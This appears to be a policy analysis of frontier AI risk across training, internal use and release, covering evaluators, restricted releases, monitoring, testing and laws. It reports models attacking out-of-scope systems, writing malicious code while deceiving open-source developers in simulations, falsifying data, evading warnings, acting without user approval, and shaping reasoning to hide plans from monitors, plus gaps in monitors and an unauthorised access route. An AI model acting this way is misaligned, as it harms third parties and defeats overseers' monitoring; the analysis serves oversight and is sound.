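METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's review gives the public a second opinion, but the public can't check either opinion against the unpublished evidence.

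### Evaluators placed inside companies

Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside developers' offices with access similar to that of employees. The evaluators could test the live monitoring, question the staff who run it and read incident records. METR's three weeks at Anthropic support the idea, because METR found weaknesses that would have been very hard to see without knowing the company's infrastructure. Other industries already have resident inspectors. The American nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two at each power plant.

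Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving an outside team desks, company laptops and ongoing access. Sam Altman has promised employee-like access for evaluators at OpenAI. Continuous access matters because internal systems change quickly, and a review that ends in March may describe monitoring that the company has replaced by May.

Developers worry that evaluators will see or overhear trade secrets and later take them to a competitor. Company-owned devices, restrictions on taking notes off the premises and a waiting period before joining a rival would reduce that risk. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With similar rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to join a competitor immediately.

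Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's findings could end up in court too. A company that volunteers for scrutiny therefore takes on more legal risk than one that refuses. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because inspections are meant to find problems.

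The work also takes a lot of time and money. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in but needed six, and spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Few organisations have the staff to do this at several companies at once, and staff working inside a developer have less time to test models before release. But the sum is small compared with the cost of a serious incident. OpenAI has said the break-in caused great cost and delays to its research.

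The objection about independence seems the most serious. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access, or who share an office with its staff for a year, may soften their conclusions. Rotating them helps, but each new evaluator has to learn the systems from scratch. Charnock et al. also suggest having colleagues from outside the company review the findings and barring payments that depend on the result.

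Control over publication matters at least as much. In the July investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues propose limiting redactions to sensitive details, letting evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions, and requiring a detailed public report every quarter. They also propose that serious concerns go to the board if management leaves them unresolved. Without such terms, an embedded evaluator may improve a company's security but can't give the public much assurance about it.

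### Internal use compared with public release

Internal use exposes a model to far fewer people than public release does, but it can be just as risky if the internal version lacks safeguards. Suppose a company gives 2,000 employees a helpful-only version, and one in 2,000 of them means harm. It then releases a guarded version to ten million people, of whom one in 10,000 is hostile, and the safeguards stop all but one in 1,000 of those hostile users. On average, one person in each group gets dangerous help. The company can't choose its public users as carefully as its internal ones, but it can easily reduce the internal risk. Limiting the helpful-only version to 20 employees cuts the expected number who get dangerous help to 0.01.

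An employee who gets past the safeguards can do different damage from an outsider, because the employee knows the company's systems and may have access to code and weights. Sabotage of a later model is almost entirely an internal risk, since customers rarely influence the next training run.

The risk that a model acts in unintended ways depends much less on how many people use it than on how many agents are running and what they can access. Staff can watch internal agents more closely than customers' agents, and can stop them without interrupting a commercial service. But after a public launch, customers, researchers and victims also notice faults and have reasons to report them. Inside the company, the only people looking for faults may be those whose work depends on the model. If the company never releases the model, outsiders may never test it.

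A developer can treat wide internal use as its own launch. It can start with a small group and limited permissions, let outsiders test the model at that stage, and widen access only after reviewing what happened. OpenAI was able to pause its long-running model before many people depended on it largely because it had begun with limited use.

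## Releasing a model and monitoring its use

After a developer releases a model, users connect it to tools and data that the developer did not choose. Some people attack the model directly. Others use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file in the hope that someone else's agent will read and follow them. An agent that sorts a customer's email could encounter such text every day, even if it never did in a sealed test.

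Attackers can also keep trying. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against a curated set of 1,810 prompt injections. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an estimated 8.5% chance per scenario that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker with 100 such scenarios could still expect eight or nine to work.

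### Protections that tests leave out

A released model also has protections that testers usually switch off. OpenAI checks conversations with Astra in two stages. A fast classifier flags text about hacking or biological and chemical risks, then a slower model trained on OpenAI's safety rules determines whether to block the answer. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it generates text and can hold back the text until a separate check is complete.

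These filters mainly stop people from misusing the model. OpenAI runs a separate monitor to catch agents that overstep their users' instructions. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end the conversation. The monitor doesn't approve each step before the agent takes it, so some harm can happen before it reacts. Its coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. For some requests that carry no lasting identifier, the monitor can send an alert but can't link the steps together or stop the run automatically.

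Instructions are another protection. OpenAI's confirmation policy requires its agents to ask the user before certain actions, such as making a purchase. In simulated workplaces designed to induce mistakes, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The benefit of an instruction therefore depends on the model, so developers have to measure it again for each new one.

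### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead it started Project Glasswing, a programme to give defenders of important software a head start. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Some could use the model through Amazon's cloud service, which offered it in one American region and only to organisations on an allow-list (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

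Defenders benefited quickly. Mozilla used the preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. Those patches will protect Firefox users even if attackers later get an equally capable model.

However, the restriction failed on the first day. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to the model the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group worked out where the model was by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup.

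Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. This may be the case Anthropic later described, in which it closed a route to an unreleased model the same day an outsider reported it.

The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, which may have helped it go unnoticed. A classifier built to detect cyberattacks is unlikely to flag harmless questions. Checking who was connecting, and from where, would have been more likely to expose the intruders. They gained access through a company that tested the model, so limiting access to a short list of customers would not have kept them out.

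David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a good reason to limit which people have access, as well as which organisations. The forum group's success is not evidence for Lindner's other conclusion, that China must already have breached the model, although a state could have used a similar route.

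According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. The company then released the next model in two configurations. It made Claude Fable 5 available for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners.

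OpenAI also gives approved defenders a less restricted version of its models, called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Anyone who steals an approved account therefore gets help that the public product almost always refuses. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue.

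### What a developer can still reverse

A developer that hosts its model can fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it loses most of that control if it publishes the weights. With Kimi K3, its open-weights model from 2026, Moonshot can add filters to its own service and publish a safer version, but anyone who downloaded the original can keep using it without those filters.

| Form of release | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
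|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Cut off one person, one organisation or everyone | Flaws that users have found, and text they have copied |
| General, hosted | Repair safeguards, ban accounts, replace or withdraw the model | Harm already done, and attack methods that users have published |
| Open weights | Publish a safer version and warn defenders | Every copy that other people hold |

The last row is why developers should do worst-case fine-tuning before an open-weights release. A cautious developer can also host the model first and publish the weights some months later, if nothing alarming has happened. The delay disadvantages researchers and small companies that want to run the model on their own machines, but it lets the developer learn from real users while it can still decide to withhold the weights.

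### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Testing a model without safeguards can make it look more dangerous than the finished product. AISI stressed this after its agents targeted real people in July, because the public doesn't get models in that set-up, with the classifiers off. AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Tests can also make a product look safer than it is, because they cover only a few of the situations that customers and attackers will create.

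An experiment by OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in measured part of the difference between research and product settings. Replacing the usual research prompts with a public product's instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100.

The result suggests that ordinary customers faced much less risk than the July tests implied. But OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, ran the experiment itself after the incident, and called it preliminary. OpenAI also attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one part of its report and to the Codex set-up in another, so it is unclear whether the figure applies to one product or both.

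A ratio is also of little use for judging the remaining risk unless the starting rate is known. In a later version of the test, OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs. If a public product's set-up cut that rate by a factor of 100, about one run in 180 would still include such an attack. Few customers would set such tasks, but some of a product's millions of users will set unusual ones.

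### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in simulations based on a real incident, and OpenAI published the findings in the model's system card. In July, AISI had seen a model attempt a supply-chain attack on a real project, which involves planting malicious code in software that other people will install. In the simulations, Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated all the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system.

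When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented people to deceive the developers, and made legitimate contributions to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

The clearer wording made the behaviour about 30 times less frequent, which supports OpenAI's finding that instructions matter a great deal. Only the scope changed here, whereas OpenAI had also changed the software. The remaining rate is uncertain because it rests on two runs. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, or about 5 to 140 cases in 10,000 similar runs.

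Astra tried to ask the user for permission to act in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning had already identified the messages as automated. A product that lets an agent ask for approval therefore also has to make the agent wait for the user's answer.

Astra made no attacks in OpenAI's test with planted targets, but it left the scope in 12% of AISI's runs with the vaguer instructions. OpenAI's test covered only two planted services, as OpenAI warns, so its result is weak evidence about situations it did not include.

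### Evaluation awareness

AISI's result is hard to interpret because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters when it changes how a model behaves.

Apollo Research measured how often Astra expressed such a suspicion in its written reasoning. In tests for deception and sabotage at a high reasoning setting, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples and the older GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

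Astra's behaviour in those tests looked much better than its predecessor's. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

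A model's suspicion that it is being tested can have a large effect on its score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in half of the test runs, testers will measure a rate of 3%. If it is almost never suspicious in real use, the rate there will be close to 5%.

Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model may attack a simulated company only because it has correctly worked out that nobody will be hurt. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this explains Astra's behaviour. Even if it does, that would be only partly reassuring, since models in earlier incidents wrongly decided that real systems were simulated and attacked them.

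One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model produce it, with a language model simulating the tools. A monitor then looked for actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%).

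Astra still showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these replays, while models had shown them in 0.76% of the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that awareness caused the improvement, but the check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

The replays are a better guide to ordinary work than an artificial puzzle is, though OpenAI's engineers aren't typical customers. Replaying only the last turn may also miss problems that build up over a long session. Even a rate of 0.063% would produce about 630 serious flags a day in a service that handled a million similar tasks daily.

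### When to test again

A released model can become more capable even if nobody changes its weights. Users find better prompts, build better software around it and connect it to new tools. Developers do the same when they put the model into a new product.

On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and can follow up on work through email, text messages and Slack. OpenAI reran its earlier tests with simulated time limits from four minutes to a year. Astra tried to get around a warning between 15% and 17% of the time, whatever the time limit.

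A new test revealed a problem that OpenAI would have missed if it had only repeated its old tests. OpenAI gave dots a series of tasks in one persistent environment, where the limits on what they were allowed to do often changed without an explicit announcement. Reviewers flagged moderate violations of those limits in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI found no severe violations.

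| Change after release | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New tools, accounts or permissions | What the agent can reach, and whether it stays in scope |
| Longer runs or more agents working together | Dangerous abilities, memory for instructions and contact between agents |
| A new way for customers to train the model | Refusals and abilities after hostile training |
| A change to the system prompt or classifiers | Known attacks on the whole product |
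| A better method from outside the company | The abilities that the method might improve |

A full round of testing after every small change would be too expensive, so a developer can instead run a fixed set of tasks automatically. If the model initially scores 40% on 200 tasks, a rise of about ten percentage points is too large to put down to chance and would justify a full test. The developer also needs to retest regularly, perhaps every three months, because outsiders won't always announce when they find a better method. The developer can't recall an open-weights model after a retest, but can use the results to warn defenders what to expect.

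### What to monitor

Developers need to connect activity across conversations to catch some kinds of misuse. OpenAI's threat model includes people who divide a harmful project into permitted steps and spread them across sessions, accounts and products. Connecting these steps is difficult when a business serves thousands of its own customers through one account, so OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each end user's requests. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

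The number of blocked attacks is a poor measure of safety by itself, because it may fall either when attackers give up or when they find a way past the filter. A developer can tell which has happened by regularly sending known attacks through the live product. If 20 out of 1,000 usually get through and suddenly 60 do, the product's defenses have weakened.

Monitors have to look at a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra managed this 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control over its reasoning might hide a plan from a monitor that reads only the reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage secretly, a sensitive monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every successful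 attempt. OpenAI's production monitor sometimes gave such cases too low a priority to page the security team, so detecting an attack did not guarantee a quick response.

### Withdrawing a model

A developer can often stop a problem without withdrawing the whole model, for example by ending one conversation, suspending an account or switching off a single tool. OpenAI has also trained Astra with a stricter refusal setting that it can apply to accounts it considers high-risk. Full withdrawal makes sense when the fault affects many users, or when the developer can't tell who is exploiting it.

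To shut down agents, the developer also has to stop any programs the agents have left running on other computers and cancel their passwords. If a cloud company also sells access to the model, it has to be able to cut off its customers as quickly as the developer can, so a shutdown drill before launch should include that company.

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who use it for protection. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 under a US government order in June 2026, companies lost a tool for finding their own vulnerabilities. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, warned that the restriction left defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI. Anthropic later restored access for some US organisations. A developer that withdraws a model on its own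 initiative can also restore access in stages, starting with vetted defenders while it finishes the repair.

Rolling back to the previous model lets customers keep working, but the older model isn't always safer. In OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around warnings in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for the newer Astra. Sol is less capable at hacking, so rolling back to it would make sense if criminals were misusing Astra's skills, but it could make things worse if the problem was an agent that ignored its limits.

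## What company policies and laws require at each phase

The largest AI developers each publish a safety framework that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to certain steps, including stronger safeguards. Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover these frameworks but leave most of the content to the companies. A developer's obligations during training or internal use therefore depend mainly on its own framework.

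### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented one. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

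The capability threshold a model reaches determines when duties begin. If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company must strongly protect it against theft while still developing it. If the model is High in biology or hacking, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before giving outsiders access. Only High hacking ability adds a specific duty for internal use, requiring safeguards against a misaligned model before the company runs it on a large scale. OpenAI can therefore give every employee a model that is High only in biology before its misuse safeguards are ready.

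For a Critical model, OpenAI's duties begin during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

The framework sets detailed rules for how thoroughly OpenAI must test its models. The company has to use a version that hardly ever refuses requests, the best available tools and, if it plans to publish the weights, further training. The main text has no comparable rules for containing the test. The framework also covers only very large harms, in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The July break-in at Hugging Face was far below that level.

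OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's practice separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Research workloads also stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

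The fast stop is useful, but it removes only a small part of the delay for alerts that need a human decision. If staff take the full 30 minutes OpenAI allows to settle a severe alert, the 35 seconds are about 2% of the total.

### Astra from 7 August to 3 September 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied its Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and tests.

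OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. A significant number of other workloads also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads it monitors, so agents that cost $10 million to run would cost about $12 million with monitoring.

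OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-defended browser, and it built a complete chain of exploits that ran commands on the underlying computer.

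The test that established OpenAI's duty therefore also produced new material for attacks. OpenAI was reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, but the Critical threshold includes no rules for how a developer should store such findings in the meantime.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. By then, it had begun to encrypt the model's checkpoints and required an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The overview also acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's had.

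Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework calls for a halt until the company has specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Instead, it paused the work that fell short of its new controls, continued some of the rest, and published the controls in blog posts. On 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework. The two-week training pause is weak evidence of compliance, since OpenAI says it came after the Hugging Face break-in.

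A more generous reading is that the rule exists to prevent development without adequate protection, and that OpenAI did stop the work its new controls did not cover. The framework does not specify where the Critical standard has to appear. The delay was also expensive. OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. But the company wrote the standard, judged whether it had met it and decided when to restart, all within a month. Under the framework, an internal group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them.

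In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI offered this as an early guideline and was still writing the framework that would make it a rule.

### Anthropic's reports and its former promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on published analysis more than on safeguards tied to a phase. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on all its public models. The report must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models did. Internal models that do large-scale research without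 human involvement must always be covered.

Between these reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses such risks. The period starts from that determination, not from the model's first use. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If the current rule had applied and Anthropic had made the determination on the first day, the analysis would have been due 12 days before the announcement. If Anthropic had made the determination two weeks later, the analysis would have been due two days after the announcement.

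Review can also happen before a model is used internally, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on such a process. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide how to proceed. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review.

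Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter about training. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The commitment had some flexibility, as the May 2025 version let the company respond to a missing safeguard by quickly reducing the risk to an acceptable level in the interim.

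Anthropic (2026) dropped the unilateral commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it said, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

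A careful company's pause could raise or lower the total risk, depending on how rivals react. Suppose the careful company adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and two careless rivals add three points each, for a total of seven. If the careful company pauses, the total falls to 6.5 if each rival's contribution rises by a quarter of a point, but increases to 7.5 if each rises by three quarters of a point. Anthropic's reasoning holds only in the second case, and nobody has measured which case is closer to reality.

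The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This criticism holds even if the new policy is better, because a commitment that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little assurance.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some cases. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument and that Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. To judge either condition, Anthropic would need to know what competitors are doing in private. Neither condition would apply in a close race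 where some companies are careless.

Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April that the company can still choose to pause, and it did so in November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which its chief executive announced the pause, argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A pause on general release protects the public from misuse, but does not by itself stop training or internal use.

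### Google DeepMind's reviews

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, for automated machine-learning research and, more tentatively, for models that might undermine human control. The company tests models periodically to detect early when one is approaching such a level.

When a model reaches a capability level, Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for its weights, which matters as soon as they exist, and reviews a safety case before external launch. The 2025 version of its policy extended these reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models that reach advanced levels of automated research. A model with dangerous hacking skill and modest research skill could therefore enter wide internal use without a review.

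### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The law explicitly covers internal use. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the developer reviews its precautions when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively". It also sets no minimum standard for the precautions, so a company can comply by publishing and following a weak plan.

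Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". If reports are exactly three months apart, a six-week period of internal use like that of Mythos Preview has about a 54% chance of falling entirely between two reports.

The duties are more concrete at release. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. But "deploy" does not cover making a model available to a third party primarily for "developing or evaluating" it, so a company can give a helpful-only model to an outside tester without publishing a transparency report.

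Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to the weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
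- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in clearly fails the first three tests, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It might pass the fourth. The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit working exploits, not deception of OpenAI. It is less clear whether the agents' conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it did, and if the date of discovery was 20 July, when OpenAI matched the stolen credentials, the report was due by 4 August. Anthropic's three incidents at Irregular are even less likely to qualify, since Claude attacked strangers and did not try to deceive its developer.

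New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban and closely follows California's text, including on internal use. The main difference is that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The act also sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers are still preparing in December 2026 for the act's duties, which begin on 1 January 2027.

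OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, shows how one company reads these laws. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 28 May to supplement the older framework. It covers models that the company has released and, "in some cases", internal models, but the internal coverage is only for risks from a model getting around oversight. California's law gives this as an example of an internal risk, but the law's wording is broader, because "including" introduces the example without limiting the duty to it. The framework leaves out other internal risks, such as an employee's misuse of a helpful-only model.

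California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than the $2.9 million cost of discarding three days of training on 20,000 chips. The fines alone would not persuade a large company to halt a run, though the publicity may matter more.

### The European Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act appears inconsistent about the phases before release. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before they are "placed on the market or put into service". But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The code of practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, applies its duties "along the entire model lifecycle".

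The EU AI Act does not regulate training runs or laboratory tests as such. But when a company places a model on the European market, it becomes a provider and must show that it dealt with the risks, including those that arose during development. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, uses it internally from June and starts selling it in Europe in September. A careless test in March does not itself breach the Act, but the company breaks the law in September if it has no adequate risk assessment by then. It can't produce a good assessment unless it started months earlier.

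Some duties arise before the sale. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's condition for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, so the company may know before training ends. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

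The code's signatories have agreed to more than the Act's wording requires. They test models at chosen points during development and carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on sale. They also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

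This reading leaves a large gap, because a company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell and keeps it for its own researchers may never become a provider of that model. The Act's recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, excludes models used for purely internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's production code is arguably essential to its products, but the argument is weaker for a model used only in research, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

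The exemption for early testing has a limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A chatbot trial with real patients would meet this definition. A hacking test that escapes its sandbox probably wouldn't, because nobody planned to gather data in the real world.

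Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Event | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
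| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

These categories are wider than California's because they don't require mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. A break-in at a single company could count if it seriously harmed the company's property. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

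### Federal measures in the United States

No general federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models by phase. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The framework places the government's check between internal use and launch. Thirty days is long enough for serious testing, but it would have covered only the later part of Mythos Preview's 42 days inside Anthropic. Because the period is counted back from the launch date, the framework may not cover a model at all if the company keeps it for internal use and never plans to release it.

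The government soon used compulsion as well. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, since OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

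Export controls are poorly suited to managing a model's risk because they govern who may receive a technology, not how safely its developer trains or tests it. They would not have stopped agents on servers in the United States from attacking an American company. But a developer that thinks the government might block a release has a strong reason to share its test results early, even under a voluntary scheme.

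### Liability for a test that harms a stranger

None of these rules compensates a company harmed by someone else's test. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek the penalties, and the money does not go to the victim. To get compensation, the victim has to sue under general law.

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue, but it targets intentional access without permission. OpenAI and Irregular did not intend their models to enter anyone's systems. A negligence claim fits better, but the victim would have to prove that the tester or developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss.

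OpenAI's timeline would help such a claimant, because the company let its test continue after the alert of 27 June and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July despite a more serious intrusion. A court could conclude from this that further escapes were foreseeable. In the Irregular case, the claimant would point to an open connection that a simple check would have revealed.

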